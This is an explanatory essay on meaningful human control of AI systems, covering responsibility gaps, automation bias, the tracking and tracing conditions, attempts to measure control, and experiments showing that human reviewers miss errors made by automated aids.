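# Designing organisations, interfaces, training and law so that people can answer for AI decisions

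## What it means for responsibility to follow competence and intention

When an organisation uses an AI system to recommend, make or carry out decisions, it normally names a person or body to answer for the results. Whether that is fair depends on what they knew about the system and what they could do about it. *Meaningful human control* is control that makes it fair to hold somebody responsible for what an automated system does. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to the debate on autonomous weapons in the early 2010s, when the British campaign group Article 36 argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, hospitals and decision-support software.

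Suppose a caseworker handles housing benefit applications with an AI system that reads each one and recommends paying, refusing or investigating it. She has 400 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks, and she signs every decision. In one case, the system counts a one-off back payment of wages as monthly income and recommends refusal. She approves the refusal, and the tenant falls behind on the rent and loses the flat.

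The office can say she is responsible because her name is on the letter. But she did not know how the system treated back payments, and 72 seconds gave her no real chance to find out, so she lacked the competence that her signature implied. The managers bought the system to catch ineligible claims and clear a backlog, but it also turned away tenants with irregular wages, which nobody in the office wanted. Responsibility follows competence and intention when the person who answers for a decision understood the system, could have changed the outcome, and had aims that the system actually served. Philosophers have turned this into two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that the behaviour leads back to somebody who understands the system and knows they may have to answer for it.

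The invented office resembles some real ones. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it.

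### The office is part of the system

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the term *socio-technical system* for the combination of technical, human and organisational elements. In the benefits office, this system consists of the software, the caseworker, her managers, the daily quota, the appeals procedure, the supplier's contract and the law on benefits. The whole system matters because a decision can go wrong because of how its parts combine, even if each part works as specified. In this case, the tenant lost the flat although the software followed its rules and the caseworker met her quota.

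The *operator* (the caseworker) supervises or uses the AI while it runs. The *deployer* (the benefits office) is the organisation that puts the AI to use, and the *provider* (the supplier) is the organisation that builds it. *Human oversight* means monitoring the system in use and correcting or stopping it. The deployer usually assigns this task to the operator.

Apart from the AI itself, a designer can change organisational processes, the interface, training and legal rules. The office could cut the caseload to sixty a day and let caseworkers send doubtful claims to a specialist. The interface could show the income figure beside the payslip it came from. Staff could practise on old cases that the system got wrong. Legal rules could entitle the tenant to a reasoned explanation, or make the office pay for every wrongful refusal. These changes depend on one another. A better screen does little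 for somebody with 72 seconds, and a right to an explanation helps little if nobody in the office can give one.

*Ability* is what a person can do, *authority* is what they may do, and *responsibility* is what they answer for. A person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. Our caseworker has authority, because the screen has an override button, but she lacks the ability to use it well. People can also have ability without authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Operators may also have formal authority but hold back from using it, because they fear the consequences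 of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right.

### Causing harm, deserving blame, paying for it

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) distinguishes moral, legal and causal responsibility. Causal responsibility is a matter of fact. The caseworker's click and the supplier's treatment of back payments both contributed to the eviction. Moral responsibility is about whether it is fair to blame somebody or demand an explanation from them. Legal responsibility is about what a court or regulator can impose, and a legislature can place it on somebody who deserves no blame.

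It does so through *strict liability*, under which a party pays for a certain kind of harm even if it took every reasonable care. Under *fault* liability, the claimant has to show that the defendant did something wrong, such as acting negligently. If the office were strictly liable, the tenant would be compensated without having to prove that anyone was careless. This helps when any carelessness was spread across a dozen people and two companies.

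Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that such schemes may have a place but warn against relying on them alone. Deciding who pays does not establish who should have prevented the harm, and a rich company may treat compensation as a running cost. Liability also covers only provable harm, so it misses risky conduct that happens to injure nobody. The worry seems right but less serious than it may appear, because an office that must pay for every wrongful refusal has at least some reason to ask why its caseworkers have 72 seconds.

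### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because nobody met the conditions of knowledge and control. The argument that AI creates such gaps goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers specify how they behave, in a manual or by common understanding. The specification lets the operator predict and therefore control the machine. So if a man burns his house down with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement for both manufacturer and operator. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the lift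 had changed its own parameters since installation, in response to traffic in that building. It may be possible to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach an optimum, but nobody can use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon, and errors along the way are part of how such a machine learns.

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines make such cases common where people have good reason to want somebody to answer for them. He thinks having an expert check the machine often fails to solve this, because the machine may have better information than the expert or work too fast to follow. The deployer may also have installed it because no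 expert was available, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote rural area. Society must then either give the machines up, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

A good reply to this is that somebody who knows a machine is unpredictable knows something important about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager cannot foresee the particular crash, but could and should have foreseen a crash of that kind. Matthias would have to answer that we cannot do without the machines, which is more convincing for planetary exploration than for a benefits office that could have hired more staff.

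His emphasis on learning also seems too narrow. The caseworker's predicament would be the same if the benefits office's software never changed after installation. Long before AI, large bureaucracies caused harms for which no one could be blamed, because so many people contributed a little that none of them had the knowledge or control that blame requires. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, and opaque software adds to it.

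Others think the difficulty is tolerable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They think the same can hold for AI if it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but they object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while those for AI are still in dispute. They add that a threshold of technical feasibility encourages everyone to leave a moral question to the engineers. I doubt the bridge comparison holds until AI has settled standards too.

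Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are four gaps, each in a different kind of responsibility. The *culpability gap*, which Matthias described, arises when a wrong occurs and everybody involved has a legitimate excuse. The *moral accountability gap* concerns the reasons people owe one another for what they do. A doctor who cannot say why an AI system reached a diagnosis cannot give the patient the reasons she is owed. The *public accountability gap* concerns the reasons officials owe citizens. When an agency automates, discretion moves from the caseworker to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees.

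The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm. A manager may sincerely believe that a product's effects on its users are not her concern. Soldiers may know their legal duties but be unable to comply because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from superiors. Closing one gap can leave another open. Compensating the tenant does not give her an explanation, and a clear explanation after the eviction does not mean that anybody could have prevented it. Blaming the caseworker does not close the culpability gap either, because it replaces impunity with the scapegoating of somebody who lacked a fair capacity to avoid the wrong.

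### Following advice too readily, or not at all

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag. The caseworker makes the first kind of error when she approves the refusal with the payslip in front of her. She makes the second if she accepts a forged document because no warning appeared on her screen.

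*Overtrust* is trust in a system beyond its actual reliability. It can cause automation bias, but a caseworker who distrusts the software may still approve its output because she has 399 other cases to get through. Telling her the software's true error rate, a remedy for overtrust, would not reduce her workload. *Complacency* is not monitoring automation closely enough, and it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes them more sharply, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The definition above matches the review's wider usage, which also counts omissions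 as automation bias.

People also reject good advice. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance *misuse* and the opposite failure *disuse*. A caseworker who has seen a few absurd refusals may start ignoring the system, even when it correctly finds that a tenant is owed more. If she did, she would make no more errors of commission, so a low count of those errors is poor evidence of good judgment. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

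### Bainbridge's ironies

Relying on automation appropriately takes skill, and automation tends to erode that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), two decades before Matthias wrote about learning machines.

Designers, she observed, often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But they leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection to which they may have given little thought. Typically he must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. He also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, whereas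 somebody facing a sudden failure has to act on very little information. Something has probably gone wrong when he takes over, so the work demands more skill than usual even though his own has declined. This problem was less visible in early automated plants, because their monitors were former manual operators who still had skills that the next generation would lack.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. People cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can sign a document without noticing what it says. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task, since designers install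 the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. The operator cannot check its rules in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear why the operator's should prevail.

The loss of practice also applies to a benefits office, even though caseworkers don't face the urgency of an overheating plant and could in principle take an hour over one file. If the system handles the easy claims, new caseworkers never learn on them, and the claims that reach a human are the ones that need the most experience.

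In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) interpret Bainbridge's "irony" as a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to reduce, and extend the idea to training, procedures and design. Requiring the caseworker to write a reason for every approval could easily become such an irony if it takes up 20 of her 72 seconds and she pastes in the same sentence each time.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that is impossible. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she proposed that the computer make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. These remedies are expensive, and the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

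## The tracking and tracing conditions for human control

Bainbridge's operator can sit at the controls and still control very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what such a person is missing. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep meaningful control over these weapons, but nobody had a theory detailed enough to base regulations or designs on.

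Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that keeping a person in the loop is not enough for human control, because the person may only push a button by reflex when a light comes on, or may influence one part of the process but not a more important part. Even someone who deliberately causes an outcome may lack the control that matters if she was in no position to know what the system could do.

### Guidance control

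Their theory starts from the debate about free will. *Incompatibilists* think that people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstance. *Compatibilists* think that an action with ordinary causes can still be somebody's responsibility, as long as it came about in the right way. Compatibilism suits the problem of automation because, if responsibility doesn't require a break in the chain of causes, a person who delegates a decision to a machine does not automatically stop being responsible for it.

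The tracking and tracing conditions draw on a compatibilist account of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On this account, a person is responsible for an action only if she had *guidance control* over it. The process that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons, and it must be her own.

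A mechanism is responsive to reasons if it would recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Somebody with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that she ought to go out, but be unable to. She has an excuse because her phobia would keep her indoors however strong the reasons became. The test is what the mechanism would do in other situations, even if she could never bring those situations about, just as a glass is fragile whether or not anybody drops it.

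A person owns the mechanism behind her decisions if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she has to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of this. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she has adopted the coin as her method and can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person doesn't own the mechanism that moves him, even if it responds very well to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

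Fischer and Ravizza described mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to mechanisms that include machines and other people. If a commander acts through a weapon, or an office acts through its software, the whole arrangement is the mechanism, and both requirements apply to it.

### How responsiveness becomes tracking

It is not obvious what it means for such an arrangement to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a more exact definition in Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

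Nozick was working on a puzzle about beliefs that are true and justified but still do not amount to knowledge. A television viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he has won and switches off. Play then resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she was lucky. Nozick's explanation adds two conditions to the requirement that a person believes something true:

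- If it were false, she would not believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the first condition, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. Both conditions are *subjunctive conditionals*, statements about what would happen if things were different. When both hold, the belief *tracks* the fact, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

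To track wolves, a classifier must label an animal "wolf" when it is a wolf and something else when it isn't, across a great variety of settings, with and without snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that didn't meet this condition, although it learned from photographs to tell wolves from huskies and then labelled new photographs without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs had none, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". Its perfect score on the test photographs could not show that it tracked wolves, because a snow detector and a wolf detector give the same answers on them.

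The tracking condition for human control requires a system to respond both to the relevant facts, such as whether there are children near a target, and to the relevant people's moral reasons for acting or holding back. If either were different, the system's behaviour would have to differ accordingly. People must be able to demonstrate and check that it responds this way, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the final effect. A probabilistic system can meet this condition, but somebody must set a threshold for how reliable it has to be, and the right threshold depends on the purpose.

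The benefits software in the invented office fails this test. The office's reason for refusing a claim is that the tenant earns too much, but the software would have recommended refusal whether the money was her regular salary or a one-off back payment. The office could improve the software, or change its surroundings so that it never receives the cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if the cars cannot interact safely with cyclists. Similarly, the office could send every claim with an irregular payment to a person.

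### How ownership becomes tracing

Moral philosophers already use the word "tracing" for cases where someone lacks control at the decisive moment but is responsible for having lost it. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone secretly drugged his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

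Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person at two times to many people and machines. Their example is an airliner's collision avoidance system, which pilots normally defer to in split-second emergencies but can override. If the system prevents a pilot from avoiding a collision, he may still be responsible if he could have checked it beforehand and did not. But his checks rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he has to take on trust. If he did all he could, responsibility passes back to whoever failed him. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can realistically check.

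The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who meets both of these requirements:

- (a) They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- (b) They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and because of their own role.

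### Programmers who know and commanders who answer

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which the condition fails even though everybody means well. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are well aware of its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

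The programmers meet requirement (a) and the commanders meet requirement (b), so the organisation as a whole has the understanding that tracing requires, but no individual has both parts. Each part is useless alone, because the programmers know that something may go wrong but see no reason to act on it themselves, while the commanders would act if they knew there was a problem. The benefits office could easily have the same gap, with an engineer at the supplier who knows how the software treats back payments and a caseworker who knows that her name is on the letter.

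A rule declaring the commander responsible would not close this gap, because he already believes he has that duty and the rule would not help him understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. This includes its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that place, whether anyone could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this even if he is unable to. There is also evidence that people who rely on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results, in which case even requirement (b) can fail despite a strict legal duty.

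So the remedy has to include training, and institutions that make people's roles clear to them. Commanders need practice with the weapon's failures, and programmers need to know that others may hold them to account for what they leave unsaid. Similarly, before a carmaker or regulator expects drivers to supervise a cruise control system, someone should check whether drivers are able and motivated to do it in practice. If they are not, new forms of training and licensing may be necessary. Besides helping to find a culprit after an accident, tracing aims to ensure that somebody could see the harm coming and had a motive to prevent it.

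The phrase "in a position to understand" is open to interpretation. A commander who skipped the proper training he was offered looks like a drunk driver, and his ignorance is no excuse, but one who never had the chance to train looks more like a man whose tea was drugged.

### Reasons near to the action and far from it

People usually have several reasons for wanting a machine to do something. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), arrange these reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. If a car steers right, the most proximal reason may be the driver's intention to steer right. Her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home safely, her wish to go to bed early and her ambition to do well at work are progressively more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, but proximal reasons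 tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action.

The scale from proximal to distal reasons also helps to sort the people who exert control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, places the driver's reasons at the proximal end and society's values and norms at the distal end, with designers and regulators exerting control from a distance. A car that will not exceed the speed limit does not track the driver's proximal reason for speeding but may track the legislator's distal one, so it can be under meaningful human control even when it does not do what the driver wants.

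*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents, points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. The benefits software does this every time the caseworker clicks "approve" on a wrongful refusal, because it carries out her instruction but defeats the office's purpose.

### Four properties, applied to a hiring system

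The tracking and tracing conditions do not specify what an engineer should build, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have. The group of 13, which included van den Hoven, developed these properties from structured discussions among engineers, designers and philosophers, not from experiments.

One of the two examples is an AI system for choosing job candidates. Applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. Software scores each applicant by linking facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned these links from interviews with the company's current employees and their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Applicants never see their scores,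 and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation. The employer wants to save on screening staff and make the company more diverse, and considers the software less likely than people to discriminate.

A *moral operational design domain* is a statement of where a system may work and what it ought to do there. Car engineers already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic an automated car is designed for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones, because a thing can be fit for a use that is wrong, as a hammer is when used as a weapon. For the hiring system, somebody would have to write down the reasons at stake, such as the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. These can conflict, since an interview scored on facial expressions leaves applicants little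 say in how they come across. The designers would then have to keep the software within the agreed limits, or conclude that nobody should use such software for hiring.

People and software also need *compatible representations* of the task and of one another's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the automation is steering when it has left the steering to the driver. In hiring, the most important representation is of competence. "Teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs, so applicants, employer and software need to share a definition of each. The software bases its definitions on whatever distinguished highly rated employees in the past. If earlier managers gave better evaluations to people who resembled themselves, the software may mistake those people's mannerisms for competence and favour applicants who share them, although the employer bought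 it partly to increase diversity.

The property concerning *ability and authority* uses the rule that the caseworker's job violated, which comes from work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, time and tools. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, she can't steer to safety, however skilled she is. Software can also have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for humans, so whatever the software is able and permitted to do must be traceable to people who answer for it.

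The hiring manager has plenty of authority, since he sets the passing score and decides whom to hire. But without an explanation of the scores, he cannot tell which ones are sound, and if he merely signs the list, his responsibility exceeds his ability. The employer could increase his ability by demanding explanations or by giving him time to watch a sample of rejected interviews. It could also reduce his authority, perhaps by requiring a specialist to agree before he changes the passing score, as long as it reduces his responsibility too.

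This property fills a gap in the tracing condition, which requires understanding but not power. A caseworker who fully understood how the software treated back payments, and knew that she would have to answer for the result, would meet both requirements of tracing and still have only 72 seconds. The inequality also leaves a gap, because an organisation could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything.

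*Explicit links* between the AI's actions and human decisions prevent this. A forward link means that whoever makes a morally important decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software later carries it out. A backward link means that an investigator can readily trace any outcome to the human decisions that led to it. If an applicant is rejected, the investigator should be able to find the people who set the passing score, selected the training interviews and decided that facial expressions were relevant, which requires records of all these decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may be more than the original tracing condition demanded, but without records nobody can check whether the condition is met. They also concede that the links are difficult to establish when many people and many interacting technologies contribute to one decision.

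The hiring system as described does badly on all four properties. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They do not claim that the four together are sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much is enough in a given case.

### Which reasons, and whose

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans. They may be the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, and these can sometimes override the operator's. Deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgment, as they acknowledge, so two people can accept the theory and still disagree about whether a particular car is under control.

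The word "reason" is also ambiguous. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes *motivating reasons*, the beliefs and desires that lead somebody to act, from *normative reasons*, the facts that count in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Researchers who had applied the theory to lorries and smart homes treated reasons as intentions, plans or anything else that motivates people, so they were building systems to follow what people want.

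Veluwenkamp thinks machines should track normative reasons rather than motivating ones, and he bases his argument on guidance control. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a desire for a high and a belief that the drug will provide it. The mechanism behind her action responds to those reasons, but she lacks control because she can't respond to normative reasons, the good reasons she has for stopping. If being moved by one's own desires were enough, the addict would have control, and the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed would lose its purpose.

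If the benefits manager wants above all to clear the backlog, software that quickly refuses doubtful claims tracks that wish very well, but it does not track the reasons she has, as a benefits manager, to pay people who are entitled to the money.

But this change creates a new difficulty. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted tracking to help identify who is in control, and it can't do this if everyone shares the reasons that a system tracks. Some normative reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning they belong to a particular person. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, this gives a stranger no reason to visit her. Others are *agent-neutral*. If I should visit her because it would add to the happiness in the world, anybody who could add as much has the same reason. Classical utilitarianism implies that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On that view, if a car tracks the reason to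 avoid killing pedestrians, the driver, the designer and the transport minister all share that reason, so tracking it doesn't show which of them controls the car.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that all moral reasons are neutral, but this would tie their account of control to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then they could no longer rely on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's for support. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that. He prefers the last option, and it seems the best of the three. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that the difficulty is real for any version of the theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven always included tracing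 as a second condition, so they lose little by giving up this use of tracking.

Restricting the tracking condition to normative reasons, those that justify an action, has a small drawback. The tracking and tracing theory openly allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. In one example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain an advantage. Under the theory, both conditions are met, because the weapon responds to her reasons, wrong as they are, and she is plainly culpable. This is hard to maintain if tracking concerns only normative reasons, because her desire for an advantage explains the attack but does not justify it. The weapon would then fail the tracking condition and fall outside meaningful human control, while the commander remained fully responsible through tracing. That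 may be a sensible verdict, but it separates control from responsibility, and the theory was meant to explain one by the other.

On either reading, a system can have somebody to blame and still be a bad system. A government could order benefits software that deters eligible people from claiming, and name an official who understands it and accepts responsibility. The public would know whom to vote out, which has some value, but tenants would still lose their flats. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore treat meaningful human control as one design aim among several, alongside protecting human rights.

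### Attempts to measure control

Critics have complained for years that the idea is too vague to use. Calvert, an engineer, finds that it still does not give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that it has no universally accepted definition. The complaint is partly fair, since both conditions rely on words such as "relevant" and "proper". Similar words, like "reasonable care", work in law, but there a long record of decided cases gives them content.

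Calvert's remedy is a general map of the people who can influence a system. The technology and its user are at the centre, with designers, trainers, regulators and society further out. An organisation fills in the map for its own case by asking who can exert control, whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so, and how they can improve the system after evaluating it. For example, a user may learn from experience, and a manufacturer may issue a software update. This works reasonably well for tracing, which is largely a matter of identifying people and checking what they know. Calvert and colleagues had earlier scored tracing numerically in automated cars by estimating how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture, because the relevant reasons have to be defined and validated separately for every system.

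Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, try to put numbers on tracking too. They adapt a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist because the road markings prohibited overtaking. In their simulation, a car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a rural road with a limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. It can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants a safe distance and not to have a car behind him for long. Each manoeuvre T receives the score

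S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢFᵢ(T)

where Fᵢ(T) is how well the manoeuvre serves person i's reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. The weight wᵢ is that person's importance, and the weights add up to 1. B(w) is a balance factor that equals 1 when everybody counts equally and falls to 0 if anybody counts for nothing.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Different weights changed the ranking considerably. The method usefully makes such choices visible, but somebody still has to choose the weights and so decide whose reasons count.

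The winning manoeuvre is also a reason to doubt the formula. A close pass lasts only moments, so averaging over the whole manoeuvre dilutes the danger to the cyclist, while a car that stays behind him loses points for as long as it stays there. The balance factor penalises a designer for leaving the cyclist out of the calculation, but it does not correct this problem. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number and cannot change their order.

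Other papers apply the tracking condition without this formula. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes it as a basis for guidelines on routine driving dilemmas. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests whether the driving decisions of vision-language models, which take in images and text, respond systematically to stated human reasons. This test is closer to Nozick's idea than a single score is, because it checks whether behaviour changes when the reasons change.

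In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with partly automated steering. In every automated trial the car failed, without warning, to detect a motorcyclist and headed for a collision unless the driver intervened. In one mode the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation gave up control whenever the driver's force on the wheel passed a small threshold. After each trial the drivers rated, among other things, how much control they had, how well the car understood their intentions and how responsible they felt. George and colleagues derived these questions from three of the four properties.

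Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pulled against each other on the wheel. They also reported less control when the car resisted their steering, and more when it gently guided them in the direction they intended. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community in Delft. The method's main limitation is that it measures how people feel, and a driver can feel entirely in control of a car that is about to hit a motorcyclist. Those feelings are still relevant to tracing, which requires people to be aware of their responsibility.

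## Whether accountable reviewers catch a machine's errors

Tracing requires somebody who knows they may have to answer for a system, and many organisations try to provide that person by having an employee check and sign the AI's output. The caseworker in the invented benefits office has this job, and with 72 seconds for each claim, it would be unsurprising if she missed errors. Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which reviewers had an easier task, with the correct answer on the screen and often a warning that the machine could be wrong. The reviewers still missed a large share of the errors.

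### A flight task with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

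The aid failed to announce six of the task's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

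Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone, because the aid helped them with the many events it got right. They avoided many ordinary lapses but made a few mistakes that unaided people hardly ever made.

The students also thought the aid could make mistakes. On average, they estimated that it announced about 82% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid may simply have described their behaviour that way afterwards.

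Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning display showed a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

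In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Asking a reviewer what she checked may therefore be an unreliable way to trace a decision, because her answer may be sincere but false.

### Making reviewers answer for their work

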